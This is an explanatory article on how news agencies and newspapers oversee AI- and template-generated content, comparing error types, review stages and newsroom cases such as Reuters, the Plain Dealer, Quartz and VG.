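# Human oversight of automated content generation in information services

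## How automated information services work and what oversight means

An information service is an organisation or system that supplies facts to the public or to clients. Examples include news agencies, library indexes, weather forecasters and AI assistants that answer questions. Many now publish text and records that software produces. Human oversight is whatever people do to keep errors in that output from reaching users, or to correct them afterwards. Services use the term both for a journalist who reads every item before publication and for an editor who looks over a feed occasionally, so it helps to ask at what stage the person checks the output and what they can see at that stage.

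### The production line

A program generates each item from source data, such as a company's results, a set of temperature readings or a journal article that needs subject headings. A person may then read the item before users can see it (pre-publication review), or a second program may test it and pass, reject or flag it (a machine check). Some services skip this checking stage. The service then publishes the item. If a news agency publishes an error, it can spread quickly because the agency's customers are newspapers, broadcasters and trading desks that reprint the item or act on it within seconds. The last stage is correcting any errors that people find after publication.

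Real production lines have extra steps. In *From lab to newsroom* (Gupta, 2025), a conversation between Reuters colleagues, staff say that the international news agency handles about 100,000 press releases a day and that a program filters out those without news value before the rest go to a language model. Anyone who checks finished items will miss the releases that the filter wrongly discards, because they never become items.

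Editorial responsibility is the duty to answer for what an information service publishes, however the content is produced. In a May 2023 memo, Reuters' editor-in-chief and ethics editor told staff that this responsibility stays with editors whether a person or a machine created the story (Roush, 2023, *What Reuters is telling its journalists about using artificial intelligence*).

### Templates and language models

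A template system inserts figures from a data feed into sentences that people wrote in advance. Simple rules choose between wordings, such as printing "rose" if this quarter's revenue is above last year's and "fell" otherwise. A language model instead writes each item anew, using its instructions and whatever source it receives. Its developers train it on a very large body of text to predict which word is likely to come next. The likely sentence is usually true when the model has a good source, but sometimes it can be a fabrication, meaning content with no basis in the source. People often call this hallucination.

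On June 30, 2014, the Associated Press (AP), the American news agency, announced that automation would raise its output of earnings stories from about 300 a quarter to as many as 4,400 (Poynter, 2014). It would use template software from Automated Insights and figures from Zacks Investment Research. An AP managing editor told Poynter that the first automated stories had appeared around the middle of July. By January 2015, AP was producing 3,000 a quarter (Poynter, 2015).

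A hypothetical company, Harrow Pumps, shows how the two technologies differ. Its revenue this quarter is $48.2 million, up 9.5 percent from $44.0 million a year earlier, but someone at the data supplier swaps two digits and the feed carries $42.8 million.

The template system prints "Harrow Pumps reported revenue of $42.8 million, down 2.7 percent from a year earlier." The rule compared 42.8 with 44.0 and selected "down", so one typing error made the figure, the percentage and the direction wrong. The error is easy to trace, and correcting the number and rerunning the template produces a correct story. At AP, too, almost all remaining errors came from wrong numbers in the input data, according to Philana Patterson, the editor who oversaw the rollout, in White's *Automated earnings stories multiply*. Earlier testing had turned up "a fair number of errors" in the system itself. A faulty rule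 in a template is serious because it repeats the error in every story that uses it.

A language model given the same bad feed will probably also report a fall to $42.8 million, but it may add a reason that isn't in the feed, such as "as demand from farmers weakened". An editor who knows the company might have doubted the figure alone, but will doubt it less when it comes with a reason. If the model also has Harrow's press release, which gives the right figure, it is hard to predict which number the story will use. It may use one in the headline and the other in the text. The model can also flag the conflict if instructed to, whereas a template system can do so only if someone has built in the comparison.

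If the data feed is correct, a template with sound rules will report revenue correctly, but a language model can still invent a quotation from the chief executive.

A Reuters research manager said in a conversation that Gupta published that the same model may return the same response twice or a different one, which is why his team assesses accuracy daily. A template that handles a hundred test stories correctly will also handle the next one correctly if its data resemble the test data, but a hundred good stories from a language model are only evidence that the next will be good, not a guarantee. AP drew the same distinction in its rules. It planned to move its template stories to spot checks, but in 2023 it told staff to treat anything from a generative AI tool as unvetted source material.

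### Kinds of error

Fabrication gets most of the attention, but it is one of five kinds of error that matter here.

| Kind of error | What happens | In the Harrow story | Can a template system do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong source data | The input is false and the item repeats it | Revenue "fell" to $42.8 million | Yes |
| Fabrication | The item contains something with no basis in the source | A quotation that nobody gave | No, unless a person wrote it into the template |
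| Misattribution | The item credits a real statement to the wrong person or body | Harrow's own profit forecast appears as the view of independent analysts | Only if the fixed wording is wrong, and then in every story |
| Omission | Something important is missing | Profit rose because Harrow sold a factory, and the story does not mention the sale | Yes, whenever the feed has no field for it |
| Outdated fact | The item states what used to be true | The story names a chief executive who left in the spring | Yes, if the feed is stale |

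Omissions are especially hard for a reviewer to catch. Each sentence in the story about Harrow's profit may be accurate, and only someone who has read the results or knows about the factory can tell that the story misleads. An editor can work out in advance what a template will leave out, because its list of fields is fixed, but a language model's omissions can change from one item to the next.

### Three rates

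The raw error rate is the share of machine-produced items that contain an error before anyone checks them. The detection rate is the share of existing errors that a given check finds. The residual error rate is the share of items that still contain an error when they reach the user. In the simplest case they fit together like this:

residual error rate = raw error rate × (1 − detection rate)

Suppose a service generates 1,000 items with a raw error rate of 4 percent, so that 40 are faulty. A reviewer with a detection rate of 75 percent finds 30 of them. The service publishes the other ten, and the residual error rate is 1 percent.

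The formula assumes that each faulty item has exactly one error and that the reviewer corrects it without adding another. Long texts break the first assumption. If an item has three errors and the reviewer has a 75 percent chance of finding each, independently of the others, the chance of finding all three is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42 percent. More than half of such items would reach the user with at least one error, even though the reviewer's chance of finding each error has not changed.

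A count of caught errors can also mislead, because it leaves out the errors that reviewers missed. If a newsroom logs 30 caught errors in 1,000 items, there may have been only 30 errors, or there may have been 100, with reviewers catching three in ten and 7 percent of the items going out faulty. Telling these cases apart requires a random audit, in which someone carefully checks a random sample of published items against their sources. Patterson's remark in White that automated earnings stories had "far fewer errors" than the old manual ones may well be right, but it came without an error rate and from the organisation that was running the system.

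### In, on and out of the loop

A human in the loop approves each item before publication. A human on the loop watches the output and can correct an item or switch the system off, but items go out without waiting for approval. If people are out of the loop, the system publishes and nobody monitors individual items.

Colford's *A leap forward in quarterly earnings stories* describes AP's plan to move partway along this scale. Editors would at first check every automated report, then, once they had dealt with the problems, let most reports through and spot-check the feed. A chatbot on a news site usually starts on the loop, because no editor can approve an answer to a question a reader has just typed. Poynter's *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025), which newsrooms can adapt, lets chatbot responses go out without prior review if the tool has clear safeguards and the editorial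 team regularly monitors it.

These labels describe a person's position in the process, which does not determine how many errors that person catches. In Gupta's article, Reuters' speed editor explained that the agency's tool Fact Genie scans a press release in under five seconds and suggests news alerts, that a journalist decides whether to publish them, and that the first alert often goes out within six seconds. That journalist is in the loop by any definition, but has a few seconds at most to judge the alert. Automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss errors because a machine produced it) also makes errors harder to catch. A few seconds may be enough to check a one-line alert, but a three-paragraph summary would need longer.

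Some editors doubt that approving every item is worthwhile. The media director of SVT, the Swedish public broadcaster, argues that insisting on a human in the loop for every AI interaction stops newsrooms from using what the technology offers and does little about its known problems, according to *Gen AI and Journalism* (Attard, Davis and colleagues, 2025). Chris Moran, head of editorial innovation at The Guardian, told Press Gazette that much of the efficiency gain is lost if people have to recheck the output. Moran's point seems hard to dispute. The SVT director's objection depends on what share of errors reviewers catch, since a reviewer who catches one in ten mostly adds delay, but catching nine in ten does a great deal about the known problems.

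### What Reuters, the BBC and The Guardian allow

Reuters, the BBC and The Guardian all promise human oversight but mean different things by it. Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi (2026), in *AI is reshaping newsrooms, but not in the same way*, attribute the differences to funding and mission. Reuters sells fast information to financial clients, the BBC depends on public funding and a reputation for impartiality, and The Guardian belongs to a trust and relies on readers' contributions. This explanation is plausible, but a comparison of three organisations based on their public documents can't rule out others.

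Reuters lets AI do the most. Its Fact Genie tool drafts headlines and some of the first short reports, of up to three paragraphs, from company press releases. Editor-in-chief Alessandra Galloni said in March 2026 that none of this goes out until a person has checked that it is correct, according to Tobitt (2026), in *News agency bosses at Reuters and PA explain differing ‘red line’*. PA Media, the British agency, refuses to put any AI-generated content on its newswire. Galloni's rule does not cover everything that Reuters automates. According to the 2023 memo in Roush, the agency produced over 1,000 pieces of economic data a month "without human intervention" and issued its first fully automated alerts in the 1990s. It is less clear how much human review applies to Super Summaries, a newer AI-driven earnings product that has added more than 3,600 companies to the agency's coverage. Ramachandran,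 in *The tools that keep Reuters journalists*, explains that journalists edit and verify the AI bullet points that now accompany 94 percent of major stories, but he describes no such step for Super Summaries.

The BBC gives AI narrower jobs and has a person check each item. In June 2025 it announced public trials of two tools, described in NewscastStudio's *BBC begins public trials of two generative AI news-workflow tools* (2025). For "At a glance" summaries, journalists use a single approved prompt to turn a finished story into bullet points, then review and edit every result. Style Assist reformats reports from local news partners into the BBC's house style, and a senior journalist checks each one for accuracy and clarity. In both cases, the reviewer can compare the output with a trusted original. The check need not cancel out the time saved. Jalalian Ebrahimi (2026), in *Balancing Automation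 and Accuracy*, puts a manual rewrite at 30 minutes and one with Style Assist at under five.

That study also describes The Guardian as rejecting generative tools, which is now out of date. Guardian News & Media's *Editorial code of practice and guidance* (2026), amended in March, permits careful use and requires "active human oversight and control". Journalists remain accountable for what appears under their names. A senior duty editor must explicitly approve any significant use in a piece of journalism, and the use must be clearly signalled to the reader. Approving a use is different from approving the resulting text. A senior editor can allow a reporter to run thousands of parliamentary documents through a language model and not read any of the results, in which case the reporter has to check them. The code does not specify how much checking is required.

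The Guardian's first AI product for readers, Storylines, seems to put people on the loop. It groups recent articles on a topic page into three narratives and writes a subtitle for each, according to Digiday's *Why The Guardian’s first reader-facing AI product isn’t a chatbot*. The model receives only headlines, which is meant to reduce fabrication. Twenty senior editors each assessed at least ten samples over two weeks. In March 2026 the tool was running on ten pages and could be switched off. Digiday doesn't mention an editor approving each new subtitle.

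## Deciding whether the machine assists experts or replaces them

Expert assistance is a use of AI in which a person who could do the work judges each output and decides what the service publishes. If no one with the relevant knowledge judges the individual outputs, the use is expert replacement, even if a person approves every item. For example, a newsroom that asks its sports editor to sign off machine-written summaries of drug trials has replaced its medical reporter, because the sports editor knows too little to judge them. One organisation can do both with different products, and a product can change from one to the other, as MEDLINE, the index of medical research articles, did when it moved from assisted to automated indexing.

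### Questions to ask of a product

1. Does someone who sees each output know enough to say that it is wrong?
2. Does that person have the time and the authority to reject it?
3. Could that person have produced the item?
4. Who supplied the facts?

If a newsroom publishes machine translations of council reports written in Spanish, an editor who could have translated a report can tell when the model has turned "rejected" into "approved". An editor who reads no Spanish can smooth the English and catch an impossible date, but would miss that error. Reviewers who could have produced the item themselves are also better at noticing omissions, because someone who has written many such items knows what belongs in one. But reviewers don't always need this ability. A lawyer who couldn't write a readable news story may still be the best person to check a court report.

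Outsiders can often estimate how much time a reviewer has, but it is harder for them to see how much authority the reviewer has to reject content. An editor who must justify every rejection to a manager, but never an approval, will approve more.

How long it takes to check a draft depends largely on where the facts came from. A reporter who interviewed the mayor can compare the draft with her notes and her memory. If the model supplied the facts, the reviewer has to look each one up, which may take as long as reporting the story.

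### The Plain Dealer and Business Insider

The Plain Dealer, Cleveland's largest newspaper, runs an "AI rewrite desk". A reporter types up notes and quotes, and an editor, Joshua Newman, prompts an in-house version of ChatGPT to turn them into an article. Newman and the reporter both check the article, according to CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026). In a letter to readers quoted in The Lamp, the paper's editor, Chris Quinn, wrote that "reporters get the final say".

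This is nominally expert assistance, because people gather the facts and the reporter who gathered them could write the story. Leila Atassi, who oversees the desk, told CJR that the model is most likely to get quotes wrong, and a reporter with the original notes is well placed to catch those errors. She also said that no error had reached publication, though she mentioned no audit of published stories.

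Time is tighter because reporters covering three suburban counties are expected to file four stories a day, according to The Spokesman-Review's *An Ohio newspaper has a new star writer. It isn’t human*. That leaves two hours per story in an eight-hour day, including interviews and the final review. Two hours is very little for a disputed land deal, though it is plenty for a rewritten press release. One staff member said anonymously that the AI stories go out with minimal guardrails, which Quinn disputes. Another said that an annual performance review had marked them down for using AI too little. If the paper appraises people this way, reporters have a reason to work from a bad AI draft instead of writing the story themselves.

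In September 2026, Cleveland.com put reporter Kaitlin Durbin's byline on a story while she was on her honeymoon. Durbin said she had neither written nor reviewed any of it, and the site removed her name and called the byline an error (Tobitt, 2026, *AI in journalism*). Somebody else may have checked the story, but a byline is poor evidence of who did the checking.

The news site Business Insider began a month-long pilot of an "AI News Desk" in December 2025. Editors pick stories from the site's archive and add a piece of news, and a customised version of ChatGPT writes an article from that material alone. An editor then edits it. The staff memo published in *Business Insider launching AI pilot for “quick news stories”* (Roush, 2025) describes a plan for a few stories a day under an AI byline. TheWrap's *After a Rocky Year, Newsrooms Push Deeper Into AI* reports that the subjects include politics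 briefs, lottery jackpots and obituaries of chief executives.

At a few stories a day, the editor should have time to compare each draft with the archive stories. Any editor could write the lottery item. The obituary is harder, because a five-year-old profile may describe a company that its subject has since sold, and an editor from another desk may not notice. So the desk counts as assisting experts when the editor on duty knows the subject. Business Insider laid off a fifth of its staff in May 2025, which probably left it with fewer people with that knowledge.

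The New York Times divides the work almost the opposite way from Cleveland's Plain Dealer, where people find the facts and software writes them up. At the Times, software helps to find facts and people do the writing. Zach Seward, who directs the paper's editorial AI initiatives, told TheWrap that reporters use AI to organise huge sets of documents, but that the published article is a "red line". Both approaches can be expert assistance, but they have different weak points. Times reporters can check every document the software finds, but may never learn about one it missed.

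### Quartz and Brown Brothers Media

Quartz, another business site, published at least 52 articles under one writer's name on October 8, 2026. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, puts the writer's output at about 20,000 words a day, mostly rewrites of other outlets' stories. To produce 52 articles in an eight-hour day without breaks, the writer would have a little over nine minutes for each.

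At that rate the average story is about 385 words long and takes a minute and a half to read. If it contains 15 names, figures and claims, and finding each one in the original article takes 30 seconds, checking them takes another seven and a half minutes. Reading and checking therefore use up the nine minutes, leaving no time to choose a story, prompt the model or write a headline. In practice there is time to read the story once and check two or three figures, but not to make a phone call.

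The subjects range from dog breeds for children to AI drug research, the energy sector and cybersecurity, and Waugh says the writer appears to be a digital marketing expert. Someone who doesn't know a field can check that a rewrite matches its source, but it takes knowledge of the field to see that the source was wrong or that the rewrite dropped an important caveat. Unless people other than the writer check the articles, the machine is replacing experts on most of these subjects. This applies only to Quartz's website, since its newsletters appear to contain original journalism.

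Brown Brothers Media buys established websites and fills them with generated text. In *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*, Dupré and Christian (2026) count many thousands of articles a month. Former insiders told them that the company had fired a large share of its writers as it adopted generative AI. They put the remaining staff at about a dozen and found more than 50 invented writers, including a supposed space-medicine researcher at the European Space Agency, which has no record of him. Ziua News carries their investigation in Romanian in *Trei frați au construit un imperiu media bazat pe AI* (2026).

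If "many thousands" means 6,000, and twelve people did nothing but review articles for 160 hours a month, each article would get about 19 minutes, twice the Quartz figure. The arithmetic alone therefore doesn't show that the company reviewed its articles too little. The articles are better evidence, since at least one included a line that anyone who read it before publication would have deleted. Tobitt reports that in April 2026 Space Daily, one of the company's sites, published a story whose first sentence was the model's statement that it had the sources it needed and would now write the article.

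Co-founder Justin Brown told Futurism, which ran the investigation, that the false bylines and credentials were wrong and that the company had stopped using them in May. The company says human editors are now "responsible for reviewing and approving articles before publication". Futurism found that apparently fully generated articles, including personal essays, kept appearing under house bylines such as "VegOut Editorial Team". The company had halted publication by September 30, according to *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Dupré and Christian, 2026).

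Business Insider's public statement, quoted in MediaPost's *'Business Insider' To Publish AI-Created Stories Under Business AI Byline*, also makes human editors "responsible for the overall quality" of what it publishes. The two promises are nearly the same, so a reader can't tell from a policy page which kind of service it belongs to.

### The case for replacement

A publisher could admit to having replaced its experts and argue that users are better off:

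1. The machine's residual error rate is no higher than the experts'.
2. The machine costs less.
3. Some of the saving reaches users, as lower prices or as faster or wider coverage.
4. So users gain.

Replacing experts looks right for some products. Experts make mistakes too, and someone who wants last night's lottery numbers has no reason to care whether a journalist typed them. Business Insider's editor-in-chief, Jamie Heller, defends her AI desk by saying that further reporting wouldn't add much value to such stories and that reporters can spend their time on work only they can do. Gina Chua, who runs a centre on journalism and AI at the City University of New York, told CJR that AI can plausibly write simple stories, which will win no prizes but will communicate the information reasonably well. She added that they will do so better if a person looks at them first.

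Automation usually does save money on a single item, though a fair comparison includes the cost of audits and corrections. Whether the savings reach users depends on the service's owner. Most of the dispute is about error rates, and an average error rate can hide wide variation.

### Rare cases

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 items, 9,800 are routine and 200 are unusual, such as the results of a company that has just merged and changed its reporting currency. The experts get 2 percent of the routine items and 5 percent of the unusual ones wrong, while the machine gets 1 percent and 40 percent wrong.

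| | Routine errors | Unusual errors | All errors | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 196 | 10 | 206 | 2.06% |
| Machine | 98 | 80 | 178 | 1.78% |

The machine has the lower residual error rate, but people often act on the unusual items. If an error in an unusual item does ten times as much harm as an error in a routine one, the experts' errors do 296 units of harm in total and the machine's do 898. The error-rate premise must therefore be about harm, or at least hold separately for the unusual items.

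A service can send unusual items to people if someone can define "unusual" in advance, for example as any story that mentions a death or any profit that has more than doubled. This doesn't help with cases that nobody foresaw. It also assumes that the service still employs people who can handle the hard items and that they have kept their skills.

### Loss of skill

People who stop doing a task may get worse at it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of this among clinicians. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced software to spot growths during colonoscopies. They counted only procedures the doctors did without the software. The doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 28.4 percent of 795 procedures in the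 three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4 percent of 648 procedures in the three months after.

That is a fall of 6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. The result is worrying, but the study wasn't randomised. If the doctors reserved the software for patients who seemed likelier to have adenomas, for instance, their unassisted results would have dropped without any loss of skill.

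Randomised experiments deal with that problem but use much simpler tasks. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran trials with 1,222 people in total. In one, participants worked through 15 fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers removed the assistant without warning after 12 problems. On the last three, participants who had lost it got fewer right than those who had worked alone throughout, and skipped almost twice as many, according to The Decoder's *Just ten minutes of using AI as an answer machine*. A second, more tightly controlled experiment also found a drop in correct answers, but the difference in skipping was not statistically significant overall. The drop was largest among the roughly 61 percent of AI users who had mainly asked for direct answers.

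People don't forget fractions in ten minutes, so the experiment probably measured willingness to make an effort more than lost ability. But a reviewer who won't make the effort also misses errors. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People asked for help more often when it cost less, and those who asked did worse once help was removed, though this may be because weaker solvers asked more often.

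Skill loss is a greater danger for a service that relies on reviewers than for one that has fully replaced its experts and has no reviewers left to get worse. The Polish doctors were being assisted when their detection rate fell by about a fifth. A service that relies on reviewers can slide into replacement without anyone deciding that it should. If 4 percent of items are faulty and a reviewer finds 75 percent of the errors, the residual error rate is 1 percent. If the reviewer's detection rate fell as the Polish doctors' did, it would drop to roughly 59 percent, and the residual error rate would rise to 1.6 percent. None of these studies tested editors, so the size of the fall is only an illustration. A greater worry is that the newsroom would log fewer caught errors and might conclude that the machine had improved.

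Reviewers can maintain their skills by writing some items without AI, and a service can compare that work with what they did a year earlier. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), a mathematical model of how firms invest in skill, treats a worker who performs below the AI's level as someone who lowers output today but gains skill by doing the work. A firm that looks only at this quarter's output will stop giving workers that practice.

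Not every skill is worth paying to maintain. Qazinform's *AI tools may weaken professional skills over time, studies suggest* mentions accountants who lost their automated software after using it for more than a decade and found they had forgotten how to do some routine tasks. That may not matter much if the software rarely fails. In *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University, says he hopes people will think about which skills they want to keep and which they are willing to outsource. A service has to keep the skills it needs to check the software's output and to carry on working when the software fails.

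At the Plain Dealer, the skill at issue is writing. In the newsletter *AI Didn't Write This*, a journalist who started in 1985 complains that AI has robbed reporters of "at least half the job". Hannah Drown, who covers Lorain County for the paper, disagrees. She told The Spokesman-Review that she still outlines the story and decides what the news is. Her answer is good as long as reporters really do that. But many reporters also discover while writing up their notes that they forgot to ask something, such as what a deal will cost, and a fluent draft can hide the omission.

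### Where the next experts come from

Quinn's column caused an outcry in February 2026 partly because it described a recent graduate who withdrew from a reporting fellowship after learning it involved no writing. A member of his staff told The Spokesman-Review that AI tools risk depriving younger journalists of on-the-job training. Beginners learn to get names right and notice what is missing by writing short, dull stories, which are also the first stories a newsroom automates.

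Quinn has suggested giving the rewrite job to new graduates so that they learn what makes a good story. They might learn this, but graduates who have never written such stories could not yet have produced the item themselves, so the reporter would have to do almost all of the checking.

Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 52 software developers that gives some reason for doubt. According to Qazinform, developers who had an AI assistant for a coding task averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, against 67 percent for those who worked without one, and the AI group struggled most with finding and diagnosing errors. Finding errors is a reviewer's job. Developers who used the assistant for explanations instead of handing the work over to it did not show the same drop in scores. Anthropic sells AI assistants, so it had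 no commercial reason to want this result.

Other studies suggest that the design of the tool matters a lot. Bastani and colleagues gave nearly 1,000 high-school students ordinary maths practice, a chatbot that supplied answers, or an AI tutor that made them work through the problem. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) reports that practice scores rose by 48 percent with the chatbot and 127 percent with the tutor. In an exam taken without AI, the chatbot group scored 17 percent worse than students who had practised without it, while the tutor did not lower scores. Tsipursky also cites a field study which suggests that inexperienced employees kept what they had learned with AI's help.

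Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with detection software later did better in the colonoscopies they performed. The study used existing records and covered only six endoscopists, so it is weak evidence, but it does count against the idea that training with AI always leaves people less able.

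*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why the question may stay open. Data on AI adoption reveal much more about how people use their existing skills than about whether the next generation is acquiring any. The paper explicitly does not claim that current evidence proves skills are eroding at scale. A newsroom could therefore report good productivity figures for ten years while its experienced editors retire, and only then discover that it has trained nobody to replace them. Each newsroom also has a reason to leave training to others, since competitors can hire the people it trains.

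### Experts as suppliers and auditors

Replacement seldom removes the need for experts entirely. Business Insider's tool writes from articles that its journalists reported, and that archive becomes dated if nobody adds to it. Quartz's rewrites depend on other outlets' original reporting. Brown Brothers Media published an investigation of Los Angeles recycling that closely copied one by CBS8, a San Diego television station. *Staff journalists sacked and misleadingly replaced with AI writers* (Waugh, 2026) reports that when Clickout Media, a marketing agency, took over the gaming site Videogamer, staff learned that they would have to reapply for jobs training AI "writers".

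A service also needs experts to check whether its error rate is still low. Without someone who can recognise an error, the claim that the machine does no worse than people is a guess, and it may become false when the supplier updates the model or the subject changes. But having experts doesn't guarantee that the service will find out. De Véricourt and Gürkan, cited in *Managing the Human Fallback*, argue that people who supervise AI output can fail to learn whether it beats their own judgement, because they are biased in what they verify.

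A defender of replacement can answer that this requires some experts, not one for every item. A few people auditing a random sample could notice when a service's output is getting worse, and they would cost far less than a full staff of reviewers. That seems right for routine products. But auditing doesn't solve the supply problem, because a site can save money by rewriting reporting that others pay for, and if enough sites do so, there will be less reporting to rewrite.

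### Services that would not otherwise exist

Comparing the machine with experts is irrelevant if no expert was going to do the work. AP began using templates to cover the earnings of thousands of small companies that nobody there had been writing about. The Plain Dealer closed most of its outlying bureaus more than a decade ago, and its newsroom has shrunk from about 400 people in the late 1990s to 71. Its rewrite desk therefore restores suburban coverage that readers had lost. "We're using AI because we don't have resources to do it any other way," Quinn wrote in an exchange, quoted by Poynter, about the paper's animated AI videos.

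The best argument for replacement is that readers would otherwise get nothing, which lowers the standard the machine has to meet. Its output has to be accurate enough that readers are better off with it than without it, even if an expert would do better, and readers have to know that a machine produced it. Poynter points out that neither of the videos it describes carried an AI disclosure.

Nick Diakopoulos, who studies computing and journalism at Northwestern University, doubts that cheap automated coverage can fully replace reporters' work. He told The Spokesman-Review that today's tools struggle to assess a source's credibility, identify what matters to a community and pick out a story's main point. Reporters in Cleveland still do much of this, but a service that generated suburban news directly from meeting transcripts would have nobody to do it.

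Publishers can take the argument too far. Dupré reports in *Quartz Fires All Writers After Move to AI Slop* that Quartz had an editorial staff until 2025, when its owner, G/O Media, sold it and dismissed almost all of them. The new owner might reply that falling traffic from Google and social media has made web journalism so hard to fund that the site would otherwise be empty. That could be true, but the owner would need to support it with evidence from the accounts. Brown Brothers Media has a weaker claim because it bought working publications and fired writers who were producing them.

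It is sometimes better to publish nothing. One Brown Brothers site ran mental health advice under the name of an invented Dublin psychologist, and a troubled reader would have been safer without it. The company's articles often ranked at the top of Google News, where, according to Dupré and Christian, they crowded out real journalism, so people who never chose to read a Brown Brothers site were also worse off.

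## Choosing where in production the human check goes

A service whose staff can recognise errors still has to decide when they should look for them. They can examine the source data before the machine writes, test the system before launch, read each item before publication, or monitor the output afterwards. An early check can remove a fault from thousands of items at once, but it can't catch errors that arise later. A check on the finished item can catch errors from every earlier stage, but staff have to repeat it for each item while users wait.

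Newsrooms often start by asking which AI model is best. Editors at Fjell-Ljom, a local paper in Røros, Norway, that has tried AI on hundreds of stories since January 2026, began the same way. Vold (2026), in *Redaksjonen må eie arbeidsflyten, ikke bare testen*, reports that they came to care just as much about how they organised the work around the model. Errors arose when the task was unclear, the model lacked context, or nobody had decided where a person must check.

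### Source data and templates

An editor can read a template's sentences and rules once, and every later story benefits. For the data feed, someone has to write rules that hold back suspicious items. In the Harrow Pumps example, a rule that compared the feed with the company's press release would have caught the swapped digits and held the story for an editor.

Checks at this stage take very little staff time per item. Suppose an editor and a programmer spend a total of 40 hours writing such rules for a service that publishes 12,000 earnings stories a year, which is 12 seconds per story. If the rules hold back 2 percent of the stories and let the rest go out without delay, an editor who needs five minutes for each held story will spend another 20 hours a year on review.

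The rules catch only the errors their writers thought of. A false figure passes if it looks plausible, or if the second source repeats a misprint from the company's own press release.

Checking the source also can't stop a language model from adding something. Fjell-Ljom asked its model to summarise the minutes of a meeting, and several times the summary included quotations, although the minutes contained none. The substance of the quotations wasn't exactly wrong, but nobody had said them. An editor who checked only the minutes would not have found the problem. This is one reason to use language models only for jobs that need them, and Fjell-Ljom uses fixed rules wherever they can do the task.

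### The release test

In a release test, people judge a sample of the whole system's output before any user sees it and decide whether to launch. The test is good at finding frequent errors, including those that arise only when the parts work together, but bad at finding rare ones. If one item in 1,000 contains a serious error, a test of 200 items has only an 18 percent chance of including at least one of them. At five minutes an item, that test takes about 17 hours, which delays the launch but not the items produced after it.

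A release test can also show that a product isn't worth having. Reisjå and Løvlie (2026), in *The GenAI Catch-22*, followed four large Norwegian news organisations (the broadcasters NRK and TV2 and the newspapers VG and Dagbladet) through the parliamentary election of September 2025. In January, TV2, VG and Dagbladet planned chatbots that would answer readers' questions about politics. By the end of the summer they had dropped the idea, because the systems weren't accurate enough and readers in user tests showed little interest.

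VG had reason to expect better, because its chatbot for the 2024 US presidential election had been popular and answered around 100,000 questions. But 22 parties ran in the Norwegian election, which VG's AI manager thought made the task harder, and readers asked more detailed questions about their own country's politics. A good result on one subject is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot will do well on another, and testers need to ask the kinds of questions that users will ask.

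A test result also goes out of date when the supplier updates the model. Fjell-Ljom avoids this by running models from Mistral, a French AI company, on its own machine, where the model changes only when the paper replaces it. But local models aren't always as strong. The paper can still change its instructions to the model, and Vold concedes that the paper has no fixed set of test cases to rerun when it does, though it plans to build one.

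### The machine check

VG, Norway's largest newspaper, publishes about 200 new articles a day. A language model proposes each article's headline, search terms and similar details, and a second model checks each suggestion before a journalist sees it. Trattner (2026), in *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, reports that in October the second model rejected about one in six attempts across all the newsrooms using the system. A journalist then checks the suggestions that pass, and in some newsrooms an editor does too.

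This order makes sense because the second model costs very little to run and stops the worst suggestions before they reach the journalist. If VG's rate was close to the average and each article took one attempt, the second model would have stopped about 33 suggestions a day. If a journalist would have spent a minute on each, that saves the newsroom about half an hour a day.

But the rejection rate, like a newsroom's count of caught errors, doesn't measure how good the check is. If the second model rejects 100 of 600 attempts, there may have been 130 faulty ones, of which it caught 100 and missed 30. Or there may have been only 50, of which it caught 40 while also rejecting 60 good attempts. To find out, a person would have to review samples of both the rejected and the accepted attempts.

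A machine check works best on errors that show up when the program compares the output with its source. At Fjell-Ljom, the invented quotations became less of a problem once the editors added a step that has the model check the quotations in its own answer. A simpler program could do part of this job by searching the source for the exact words, though it would also flag every quotation that the model had translated or shortened. Neither method helps if the source is wrong. If the checking model misreads an ambiguous word the same way the writing model did, it will approve the mistake.

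A machine check can also create work for staff. NRK hired a company to build a system that would check politicians' claims during live debates. NRK's AI manager told Reisjå and Løvlie that a debate might contain 300 claims, with perhaps three worth checking, and that the software couldn't identify those three. NRK also wanted to analyse some 10,000 TikTok videos for misleading narratives. It settled for something much simpler because its staff couldn't read 10,000 AI-generated fact checks any more than they could watch 10,000 videos. Before buying a program that raises flags, a service should estimate how many it will raise and decide who will read them.

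### The person who did the underlying work

In September 2023, an AI-written summary in VG stated that someone had shot the footballer Erling Haaland. A photographer had actually taken pictures of him posing as a Viking, and the model misread one word, according to Social Europe's *AI Didn’t Take Our Jobs. It Turned Them Into Checking*. The article's writer would have spotted the mistake immediately.

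Bergens Tidende (BT), a regional daily that belongs to the same group as VG, relies on this knowledge. Its reporters publish 15 to 20 stories of their own a day. The paper doesn't let AI write them, but a model writes a short version of each finished story. The reporter has to check the short version, and then an editor checks it. BT's development editor told Trattner that the reporter's check takes between a few seconds and a couple of minutes, and that writing the short version by hand takes three to five. The editor's check adds a minute or two.

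These times are one editor's estimates, and nobody at BT has measured them. Trattner discloses that BT and its owner, Schibsted Media, help fund the research centre he directs, and that he is preparing a grant application with Fjell-Ljom.

If the estimates are right, reporters save between one and five minutes a story. The editor's time doesn't affect the comparison if an editor would also review a version written by hand. The whole newsroom saves between 15 and 100 minutes a day, minus the time spent correcting the roughly one version in ten that needs a fix. That saving is worth having, but it is too small to fund another reporter.

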